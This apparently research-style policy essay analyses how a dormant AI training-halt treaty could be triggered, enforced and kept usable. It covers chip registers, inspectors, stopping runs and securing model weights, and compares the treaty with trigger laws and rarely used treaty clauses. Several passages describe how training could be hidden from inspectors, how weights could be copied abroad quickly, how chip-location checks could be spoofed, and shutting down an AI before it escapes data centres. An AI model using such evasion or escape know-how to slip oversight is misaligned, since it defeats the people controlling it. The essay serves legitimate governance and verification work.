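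Besides allowing local prosecutors to bring charges, the Texas trigger law requires the state attorney general to sue for at least $100,000 per violation and the licensing board to revoke the doctor's licence. A separate Texas law from 2021 lets private citizens sue over abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. A halt statute could similarly let AI companies sue a rival that kept training. They would have a strong motive to sue and would know what to look for, although some would surely use the lawsuits to get access to a competitor's files.

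### Medicaid laws with a number as the trigger

Several states also have less well-known trigger laws for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering the adults whom states added under the 2010 health reform. In early 2025, nine states had laws that would end this coverage, automatically or soon afterwards, if the federal share fell. Arizona's threshold was 80%, while most of the other laws would take effect at any drop below 90%.

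These triggers leave little to argue about, because the share is a published number set by Congress. They also affected politics without ever being triggered. When Republicans in Congress considered cutting the share in 2025, opponents could point out that millions of people in those states would lose their insurance almost at once. Congress cut Medicaid in other ways but kept the share at 90%.

An AI treaty's technical body would face similar pressure. If its experts knew that a score above a certain line would close an industry the next day, they would have a reason to find that the score fell just below it. The two-trigger design suggested earlier would reduce this pressure on the early indicator, but not on the finding that starts the halt.

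### How an AI halt would differ

Everyone could read the *Dobbs* opinion within minutes, and nobody seriously doubted that it overturned *Roe*. Even so, North Dakota's attorney general got the date wrong. Opponents of a halt could dispute the date, the evidence and the conclusion of a finding that people are close to losing control of AI, so judges are probably more likely to block a halt than the share of trigger laws they blocked would suggest.

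The officials who activated these laws had also wanted to do so. Schmitt boasted that Missouri was the first state to act, according to Sun Times News' *Missouri Attorney General Eric Schmitt comments following SCOTUS opinion*. A president asked to certify an AI halt would be closing some of the country's most valuable projects, possibly against the advice of the treasury and the armed forces. Same-day certification shows that the legal steps can be quick, but it is poor evidence of how soon a reluctant government would take them.

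The states needed no new inspectors or instruments either. Clinics had licences and public addresses, and North Dakota had only one to watch. Doctors largely complied without being policed, because they risked prison and the loss of their careers. AI executives might react the same way to a clear criminal penalty, but a training run is much easier to hide or move than a clinic.

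## Building the capacity to enforce a halt before it is called

Officials enforcing an AI halt might have to check thousands of buildings, many of which look like ordinary offices or warehouses. In the earlier example with nine months' warning, finding the chips took up four months of the five-month delay, even though the treaty and the statute were ready. Governments can do nearly all of this work before the trigger is met.

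### The chip register

Enforcement starts with an inventory of large clusters, which are groups of AI chips connected to work on one task. Scher and colleagues would include any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Since one newer chip can do the work of several H100s, they measure capacity in "H100-equivalents". Each party would have 120 days from entry into force to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Its register would list where each cluster is, how many chips it has and how they are connected, with serial numbers where available. Parties would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

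Most of the chips should be easy to list because so few companies own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American and know where their chips are, so the US government could probably complete most of the register within weeks by ordering them to report.

Officials would then compare these declarations with sales records. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. If a manufacturer's records show 100,000 chips sold to a company that has declared 80,000, inspectors know to look for the other 20,000. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the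 others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

An official who knows who owns a chip may still not know who is using it. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. To stop an OpenAI run without losing the work, an official would need a contact at OpenAI who can save it and another at the data centre who can then cut the power.

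In September 2026 Epoch began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). These are company totals, so an inspector could not use them to find a particular training run. Cloud providers have the information needed to find one in their billing and scheduling systems, and could probably report it within a few months of a legal order. China already has some of this information because its regulators require companies to register and test models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but a list of models does not show where a company is training the next one.

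The register would also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it rises by about a quarter every 90 days, and the register would be missing a fifth of the world's capacity just before its next update. Scher and colleagues would therefore track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

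### Is 120 days realistic?

The 120-day deadline covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the detailed timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix runs into the second year. The table compares this timetable with estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten collected. The counts cover data centres of all kinds, most of which do no AI training, so they indicate how many buildings officials might have to rule out.

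| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline in the appendix | Data centres at least this large | Recognisable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 335–1,325 | Mostly, by their cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | Day 100 | 10,000–30,000 | No, the chips fit in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | Year 2 | Unknown | No |

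The first deadline is plausible because outsiders have already used permits, company documents and satellite images to find many of the biggest sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch's July list had more than 60 large sites, running or under construction, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. By 18 November, Epoch was tracking 96 sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

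These methods also work to some extent in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier 2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But only three of the sites on the July list were Chinese. China may have few very large sites, or outsiders may have missed some.

Satellite searches for data centres stop working below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A program Joshua Clymer built to search satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn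 that a government might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it would be difficult.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether data centers could be hidden underwater. It notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

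Moving chips may take longer than finding them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but Scher and colleagues would have owners move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into monitored buildings. If 5% of the 20.2 million chips were in clusters that small, owners would have to move about a million chips, or more than 1,000 eight-chip servers a day for 120 days. If the chips used as much power as H100s, the new sites would need about a gigawatt of spare capacity. Chips stored switched off would need only a guarded warehouse, but their owners couldn't use them.

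So 120 days looks realistic for clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents if owners have a legal duty to report them. It is optimistic for clusters of 100 and unrealistic for clusters of 16. Koopmanschap and Barten did not consider legal or commercial obstacles. Inspectors first visited American chemical industry sites three years after ratification.

A halt may not need to cover the smallest clusters at first. If chips run as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s take about 12 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations and four months to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. A hundred H100s would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. A treaty that halts training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations could therefore start with a register of clusters with more than 1,000 H100s, while a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would require a much longer list. Drafters should choose the training limit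 and the cluster threshold together, and lower both as algorithms improve.

### Two agencies that started before their treaties

Governments have twice built an inspection agency before the treaty it served was in force. In early 1993, weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague. For four years its staff wrote inspection procedures, tested equipment and planned training without knowing when the treaty would take effect. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set the treaty to take effect 180 days later. The commission then trained its first large group of inspectors, and they began work in June 1997, about five weeks after the convention entered into force. Within a few years the permanent agency, the OPCW, had about 500 staff, 200 of them inspectors, and a yearly budget of around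 €60 million.

A halt treaty could copy the first four years but not the countdown, because a trigger may come without notice. Its inspectors would have to be trained and visiting sites before then.

The test ban's Preparatory Commission has certified an average of about ten monitoring stations a year since it began, which shows how long the technical work can take. But the network was useful well before it was complete. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, little more than half of the planned stations were running, and more than 20 of them detected the explosion. An AI agency could likewise begin with the biggest data centres and add smaller ones later. However, its inspectors would usually need to enter private buildings, so it would depend much more on the laws of the country it was inspecting than the test ban network does.

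### Inspectors and the right to enter

Under the Scher draft, inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If the treaty's council calls for a "challenge" inspection of a suspected site, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until it opens, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Anyone trying to hide evidence in that time would struggle to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed but could easily delete records.

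The 12 hours do not include the time needed to fly in or get a visa. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to issue multiple-entry visas to approved inspectors in advance, and a halt treaty could use the same rule.

A bigger weakness is that the United States and China, the council's first members, must both agree to each challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires only a majority of its 15-member council, which is better for catching violations but harder for the United States or China to accept.

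Permanent inspectors would avoid some of these problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant. Suppose one American and one Chinese inspector were always on duty at each of the 76 large sites now operating. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so the sites would need about 760 inspectors, almost four times as many as the OPCW had.

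Cameras and seals could reduce that number. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now but labour-intensive. The most demanding kind of audit, meant to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

No international AI inspectorate exists in late 2026. Experience with chemical weapons inspectors suggests that training the first group could take around six months once governments had agreed on procedures and found the money. Hiring may be harder, because AI companies pay the same people far more.

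### Stopping a run and securing the model

Stopping a run is the most advanced of these capacities. Developers regularly save progress during training so they can recover from faults, and the software that assigns work to chips can end a job in minutes. OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 showed that a willing company can do this quickly, and officials can cut the power if a company refuses.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology a halt might need. It gives controls at the data-centre level its top grade, meaning no technical hurdle remains. It gives only a medium grade to security for model weights, which still needs significant work. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

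That gap matters because copying a model is quick. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection can send that abroad in under half an hour, so a company with a day's notice could copy it many times. Officials should therefore cut or slow the site's outside connections before they order the stop. At 100 megabits a second, the same transfer would take almost two days. The company could then save the model in encrypted form, with the key split between itself, its government and the inspectors.

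Officials must also check that training does not start again. If a whole site shuts down, a sharp fall in power use is good evidence that training has stopped. But most proposals would let companies keep running existing models, which also uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest replacing the fast cables between chips with slower ones, because training needs chips to exchange far more data than ordinary use does. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs a company has declared and compare the results. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers.

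Regulators could build the capacity to enforce a halt within months by holding drills at a few willing companies. The first drills would probably reveal ordinary problems, such as an out-of-date phone number or a contract that forbids a data centre from disconnecting a customer.

The physical part of the activation delay depends mostly on this preparation. The estimates below are for declared sites.

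| What exists on the day | What remains to be done | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Statute only | Find the chips, get in, stop the runs | 4 months or more |
| Statute and register | Order the stop, send inspectors, check | 2–3 days |
| Statute, register, resident inspectors and past drills | Order the stop, seal the models, check | Hours |

A treaty trigger has to come before an AI system escapes, because none of this would help much afterwards. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown fairly straightforward while the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that any method would work, and they list switching off parts of the electricity grid among the ideas for further research.

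### How rivals could check each other

The United States and China would each want their own evidence that the other had stopped AI training. Under the Scher draft, both would run their own verification and receive everything the treaty's technical body learns, unfiltered.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the human methods with little preparation, but their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. The equipment could give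 much stronger evidence, but much of it is unbuilt or untested, and a determined government could probably get around it.

It is also unclear whose equipment both sides would trust, since Chinese officials would doubt records from an American chip and American officials would doubt records from a Huawei one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all the data passing between a cluster and the outside world, so that neither side has to rely on the other's processors. The design is still schematic, and the device would only collect raw evidence, which someone would then have to analyse. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since then.

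AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read, but not change, messages, code and computing records. Many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors could use existing systems. On the risk that inspectors would learn trade secrets, the article argues that governments can steal these anyway, through spies and cyberattacks.

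That reply is only partly convincing, because a rival that might steal some secrets is still worse off than one that receives them all. The objection is also much stronger while the treaty is dormant, because companies would still be competing and each side could use what it learned to train better models. Once a halt begins, the secrets lose some of their value because nobody may use them for large training runs. Drafters could therefore limit foreign inspectors to counting chips and watching drills until the halt is activated, and only then give them access to the companies' internal records.

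The United States and the Soviet Union once practised verification together. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. This helped the two governments agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. An AI version could be a shutdown drill at one data centre in each country, with the other country's inspectors present. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation of this kind carries risks. A drill would teach each side something about the other's equipment.

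Even excellent checks at declared sites would miss a hidden one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies this point to research bans, because a small secret data centre could test new methods and then train models with them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that they give most of their attention to controlling known chips, although the search for unknown chips is likely to fail first.

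### What has already started

Some companies and governments are building parts of this capacity for other reasons. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wants governments to require other frontier companies to give the same access.

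Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay in activating a halt. They would already know the company's systems, so the finding might take less than the twelve weeks METR needed for its assessment, and they could confirm within hours that a run had stopped. But they have no power to order anything, and a company that invites them in could ask them to leave. A halt statute could give them a legal right of access, and a treaty could let them report to its technical body.

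Chip-location rules come from export control. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This method is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, but not to identify the building it is in. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

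*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends such checks and remote video inspections of data centres, partly as a trial for future international agreements. It notes that these methods can detect violations but not stop them. They would also mainly cover American chips abroad, while a halt treaty requires information about chips inside the United States and Chinese-made chips in China.

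Scher and colleagues set out an illustrative path from measures like these to a full agreement. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and fund verification research. They would then open secure channels, confidentially disclose their most significant systems to each other once a year, and give notice of very large training runs. The agreement would begin only after they had negotiated limits and tested the inspection methods. The remaining stages cover the years of safety research during the halt and the eventual return to development.

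In late 2026 the two governments have an incident channel but no regular disclosures or notices. A dormant treaty would change the order of these stages, because governments would accept the duty to halt before they finished testing how to verify it. The treaty's agency would get a legal basis and a budget earlier, but legislators may refuse to ratify a duty that nobody has yet shown how to verify.

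### Cost and abuse

A register and a permanent inspectorate would cost money every year, possibly for a halt that never happens. At $200,000 each, the 760 inspectors in the earlier example would cost about $152 million a year, slightly more than the test ban commission's whole budget and roughly the price of 5,000 H100s in 2025. That is a small expense for an industry that puts more than 5,000 chips into a single building. Security, staff time and delays would add to companies' costs, and the burden would be heaviest for universities and small firms if the threshold stayed at 16 chips.

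The possibility of abuse is a more serious objection. A list of every large cluster would help an enemy choose targets for sabotage, and a government could use it to pressure companies it disliked. Inspectors could pass secrets to favoured firms. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power and hinder innovation. They would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips, protect confidential data by technical means, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

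Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their system, which also tracks leading researchers, but argue that the current course is more dangerous. Whoever controlled a superintelligent system, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it asks legislators who doubt that to accept a definite increase in state power to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

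A dormant treaty can answer part of the objection by collecting less information. A register limited to sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would add little to the danger of sabotage, because many of those sites are already on a public map. Tracking researchers also seems unnecessary for a six-month halt. At the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, and a somewhat lower compute limit could offset that.

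The Scher draft would allow equipment that lets the treaty's council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Such kill switches need particular caution because a hacker or hostile government that gained control of one could shut down hospitals and banks that depend on AI. Cutting the power by hand is slower, but it requires someone at the site, who can question the order.

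## Clauses first used after long disuse, and how to keep one ready

A government could build the register, train the inspectors, pass the statute and then not need any of it for twenty years. By then most of the officials who negotiated the treaty would have retired, and their successors might never have read it. Governments have used other clauses for the first time years or decades after agreeing to them.

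| Clause | Years unused | From event to first use | An occasion when nobody used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | 52 | 1 day with a condition, 21 days in full | Russian missiles in Poland, 2026 |
| EU mutual assistance clause | 6 | 3 days | Drone strike on a British base in Cyprus, 2026 |
| EU Temporary Protection Directive | 20 | 8 days | Refugee arrivals in 2011, 2015 and 2021 |
| EU fiscal escape clause | 8 | 12 days | Euro-area recession, 2012–13 |
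| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 10 | About 6 years, plus 30 days' notice | Most of those 6 years |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | 33 | 17 days | Covid-19, 2020 |

The table makes dormant clauses look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out those that have never been used. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, but none did in the convention's first 28 years, although the United States repeatedly accused other parties of violations. Since 2001, the African Union has had the right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015, its security council threatened to use this right in Burundi and authorised a force of 5,000. Burundi refused to admit the troops, and the following month the union's heads of state dropped the plan.

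### A statement written overnight

Buckley (2006), then NATO's assistant secretary general for defence planning, recalls that when hijackers attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, the alliance had hardly discussed terrorism and its staff had no instructions from member governments. Article 5 covers an "armed attack", and officials spent part of that evening debating whether an airliner counted as a weapon. To distinguish the attack from the terrorism that several allies already lived with, they chose two criteria, its scale and whether someone abroad had directed it.

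Nobody could yet prove that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been organised abroad, so NATO staff wrote that Article 5 would apply "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". According to The Foreign Service Journal (2024), most ambassadors agreed at once when they gave their views one by one, but some were still waiting for instructions and the Danish ambassador had to consult parliament. All 19 allies approved the text about 24 hours after the attacks. They lifted the condition on 2 October, after the United States presented its evidence.

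A few allies had hesitated until NATO's lawyer assured them that each country would decide for itself what help to give, and that any joint operation would need another decision. The help was modest. At the United States' request, the allies agreed on eight measures, and seven NATO radar aircraft patrolled American skies until May 2002. Buckley shares the frustration of those who think the United States could have made more use of the alliance.

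A treaty council could copy the "if" clause by deciding that a halt will begin once a named test confirms a suspected danger. Governments would then have 20 days, or however long the test took, to prepare. But a lawyer could not give the same assurance about a halt treaty, because its purpose is to fix in advance what each party must do.

On 20 November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, near where European troops were training for a possible mission to Ukraine. Poland's prime minister called it a probable provocation, and Russia denied responsibility. The allies held emergency talks and sent a surveillance plane. Some Poles wanted to shoot down approaching missiles over Ukraine, but NATO's secretary general said there was no consensus on this, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). It is debatable whether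 three missiles that may have been sent on purpose amount to an armed attack, and no ally had to answer that question.

### Refused twice, then adopted in eight days

The EU wrote the Temporary Protection Directive in 2001, after the wars in Yugoslavia. It lets governments give residence permits, shelter and other help to a large group of refugees without examining each case. The European Commission must propose activation, and the member states' governments then decide by qualified majority.

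Italy and Malta asked for the EU's Temporary Protection Directive to be activated in 2011, when people were fleeing Tunisia and Libya, but other governments replied that the conditions were not met. It also stayed unused in 2015, when about a million people reached Europe by sea, and in 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) partly blame the voting rule, since a crisis usually affects only a few countries badly and they cannot reach the threshold alone. By 2020 the Commission had concluded that the directive was out of date and proposed repealing it.

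Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and eight days later the member states unanimously activated the directive. The legal scholar İneli Ciğer had spent years studying why they had never done so before. She had listed six reasons, including the vague definition of a "mass influx", the complicated procedure and the difficulty of winning the vote. The definition, procedure and voting rule had not changed by 2022. She now thinks the six reasons came down to a lack of political will, and that governments were more willing to help Ukrainians because they saw them as fellow Europeans.

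Political will was probably not the only difference between 2015 and 2022. More than 1.2 million people left Ukraine in about ten days, more than crossed the Mediterranean in all of 2015. Ukrainians could also enter the EU without a visa for 90 days, so refusing to activate the directive would not have kept them out. But the directive's definition is so loose that the 2015 figures would surely have met it if governments had wanted them to.

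The EU nearly repealed the directive before ever using it, and the repeal proposal was still pending after the directive had succeeded. ECRE's *The TPD proved highly efficient in Ukraine response*, an editorial by a network of refugee organisations, criticised the European Parliament for still being on course to support repeal. The EU eventually kept the directive. A halt treaty unused for twenty years would look just as obsolete to a government short of money.

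### Two clauses that were easy to invoke

Article 42.7 of the EU's main treaty obliges members to help any member that suffers armed aggression "by all the means in their power". The attacked country can invoke it alone, without a vote. France did so on 16 November 2015, three days after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Within weeks most other members had increased their contributions to existing military missions, which freed French troops to go home or fight Islamic State. As with NATO, each government chose what to offer.

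No member has used the clause since. In March 2026 an Iranian-made drone hit a British air base in Cyprus, which is in the EU but not NATO. The base is British territory, so the clause may not have covered it. *EU ambassadors hold private discussions on mutual defence clause* (Skujins, 2026) reports that Cyprus's president afterwards asked which countries would have to respond first if France invoked the clause again, and wanted a blueprint to answer such questions.

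EU officials had already held exercises on the clause in 2019, 2021 and 2022. Yet members have "no common understanding" of how to invoke it or carry it out, according to a document by the EU's diplomatic service quoted by the Greek news site Parapolitika. The most important exercise, for foreign ministers in early 2022, never took place because Russia invaded Ukraine on the planned date. Ambassadors held an exercise in May 2026 but left NATO out of it for the time being. Most EU members also belong to NATO and would need to know which organisation acts first.

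The EU's fiscal escape clause was even easier to activate. EU rules limit governments' deficits and debts, and a 2011 reform allowed governments to exceed those limits temporarily in a severe downturn. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the Commission proposed using the clause on 20 March, and finance ministers agreed three days later. Every government wanted to spend more, so none had a reason to object. They had not used the clause in 2012 and 2013, when the euro area's economy shrank but the most influential governments favoured austerity. The clause stayed in use until the end of 2023, which suggests that members are reluctant to end a measure they like, but a halt would be hard to keep in force.

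### When silence restored the sanctions

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions in return. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them, so the Council's resolution required a vote to keep the sanctions lifted instead of a vote to restore them. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless that vote passed. Any permanent member could veto it, so one government could bring the sanctions back.

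The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, mostly because they no longer regarded the United States as a party to the deal, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany could have used the deal's snapback mechanism at almost any time after July 2019, when Iran began to exceed its limits on enriched uranium. They preferred to negotiate, partly because Iran threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they used it.

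They finally gave notice on 28 August 2025. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, so they would have lost it if they had waited much longer. On 19 September only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September.

Russia and China called the notice invalid, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. The EU and Britain restored their sanctions within days. The mechanism prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of the UN measures, but it could not make them cooperate, and they maintained that the measures had no legal force.

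A halt treaty could use a similar rule, under which a finding by its technical body takes effect after a day or two unless the council votes to stop it. This would prevent a government from blocking a halt by staying away or asking for more time. It would do little against a Chinese or American government that openly rejected the finding, and an American official would still have to certify the finding at home. The treaty should also state whether a party that is itself in breach, or has given notice to leave, can still start the procedure.

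### Nine days in force, over four years in court

Canada passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace an older law that governments had abused. The cabinet can declare an emergency on its own, but Parliament must then confirm it. In April 2020 the federal government asked the provinces about invoking the act against Covid-19, and they opposed its use.

Canada first invoked its Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, 17 days after protesters in trucks began blocking the centre of Ottawa. Police gained extra powers to clear the streets, and banks had to freeze the accounts of people involved. The government revoked the emergency nine days later. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the cabinet had met the act's high threshold, though the head of the inquiry admitted that reasonable people could disagree.

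A federal judge ruled against the government in January 2024, and the appeal court upheld the ruling two years later. The appeal court found that the cabinet had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that ordinary laws were inadequate (Federal Court of Appeal, *2026 FCA 6*, 2026). It also called the way the government carried out the financial order "ad hoc and fraught with confusion", since banks had to decide for themselves whom it covered. The government objects that the judges had the benefit of hindsight and that their reasoning "neuters" the act (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal.

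These rulings came too late to affect the emergency, and a six-month halt could also end before a final judgment. But the next cabinet will have to consider them before it declares an emergency, and may wait longer. A halt statute should not require officials to prove that no other law would work, because a company could nearly always suggest one. It should also specify exactly whom each data-centre operator must cut off, because the banks in 2022 had to work that out under pressure.

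### What separates use from neglect

| Clause | Who can start it | Who must agree | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | Any ally can ask | Every ally | Each ally, as much as it chooses |
| EU mutual assistance | The attacked state | Nobody | Each member, largely as it chooses |
| Temporary protection | The Commission | A qualified majority | Countries that receive refugees |
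| Fiscal escape clause | The Commission | Finance ministers | Future taxpayers |
| Iran sanctions | Any party to the deal | Nobody, and stopping it takes a vote | Mainly Iran |
| Emergencies Act | The Canadian cabinet | Parliament, afterwards | Protesters and banks |
| Challenge inspection (never used) | Any party | Nobody, but three-quarters of the council can stop it | The accused state, and the accuser if it is wrong |
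| AI halt | The treaty's technical body | The council and national officials | The states whose agreement matters most |

Voting rules explain less of this record than one might expect, because governments that could easily act still waited when acting would hurt them. NATO needed unanimity and acted in a day, while temporary protection needed only a qualified majority and went unused for two decades. A single government can demand a challenge inspection, but it would have to reveal some of its intelligence, the inspection might find nothing, and it could expect the accused country to demand one in return.

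In most of the first uses, governments could decide how much to contribute, or the burden fell on someone else, and this explains more of the speed. A halt would close projects in the two countries whose consent it most needs. None of the six first uses put such a burden on the countries whose consent mattered most. As with the abortion trigger laws, the speed of these decisions is therefore weak evidence of how quickly governments would activate a halt.

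Most of the events that prompted quick action were also sudden and public. Iran's breaches and the arrivals in the Mediterranean, by contrast, accumulated over years, so governments had many chances to decide that the latest increase was not yet serious enough. Evidence about AI is likely to build up in the same way, which is a reason to write the trigger as a measurement whose result requires the council to meet, even if the measurement does not determine what the council decides.

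Rehearsal does not distinguish the two groups. NATO's staff had no plan for a terrorist attack on the United States and still finished their work overnight, while no government has used the EU's mutual assistance clause since officials began practising it. Practice probably matters more afterwards, when banks, border guards or data-centre managers have to carry out the order.

### Whether a neglected treaty lapses

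A treaty does not expire merely because nobody has used it. The International Law Commission considered disuse when it prepared the Vienna Convention and decided not to make it a separate ground for ending a treaty. In its view, a neglected treaty ends only if the parties' conduct shows that they have all agreed to abandon it. Years of inaction under a dormant duty would not show such agreement if the duty was never triggered, because the parties had nothing to do. Unpaid contributions, empty posts and cancelled meetings would be better evidence that they had abandoned the treaty.

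France made the argument in 1973, when Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. They relied partly on a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, which France said had lapsed with the end of the League of Nations. The International Court of Justice ended the case without deciding the point, though four dissenting judges thought the treaty was still in force. France formally withdrew from the treaty in 1974, despite its claim that it had lapsed.

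Neglect is more likely to weaken a treaty's meaning. Under the Vienna Convention, courts interpret a treaty partly by what its parties have done in agreement with one another. Suppose a model plausibly passes the trigger three times, and each time the parties all decide that the evidence is too weak. A company could then argue that the parties have agreed on a higher threshold than the text suggests. The council can reduce this risk by recording why it did not act and stating that its decision sets no precedent.

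A government might also plead that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this plea only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary tried this after abandoning a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube. It cited the end of communism, the project's falling profits and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, partly because the agreement had allowed for new knowledge.

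A government facing a halt would probably argue that its economy had come to depend on AI more than anyone foresaw when it signed. Drafters can weaken that argument by stating in the preamble that they expect AI to become more capable, cheaper and more important to national economies, and intend the halt to apply regardless. The Vienna Convention normally requires a state to give three months' notice before acting on such an argument, except in cases of special urgency. That exception weakens the safeguard, because every government involved would describe a halt as urgent.

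### Keeping the halt usable

The treaty's council should rehearse the decision to halt training every year, in addition to the shutdown drills at data centres. The treaty's technical body would send each government a simulated finding, and officials would have to obtain the signatures a real halt needs. The evidence should be ambiguous, with one test result just above the trigger, another below it, and a company that refuses access. An exercise with an obvious answer would teach officials only how to use the software. Ministers should take part at least every other year, since they are the ones likely to hesitate.

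The EU's experience suggests two further rules. Each exercise should end with written answers to the questions it raised, so that members don't have the same questions seven years later. If a crisis forces an exercise to be postponed, the council should set a new date within weeks.

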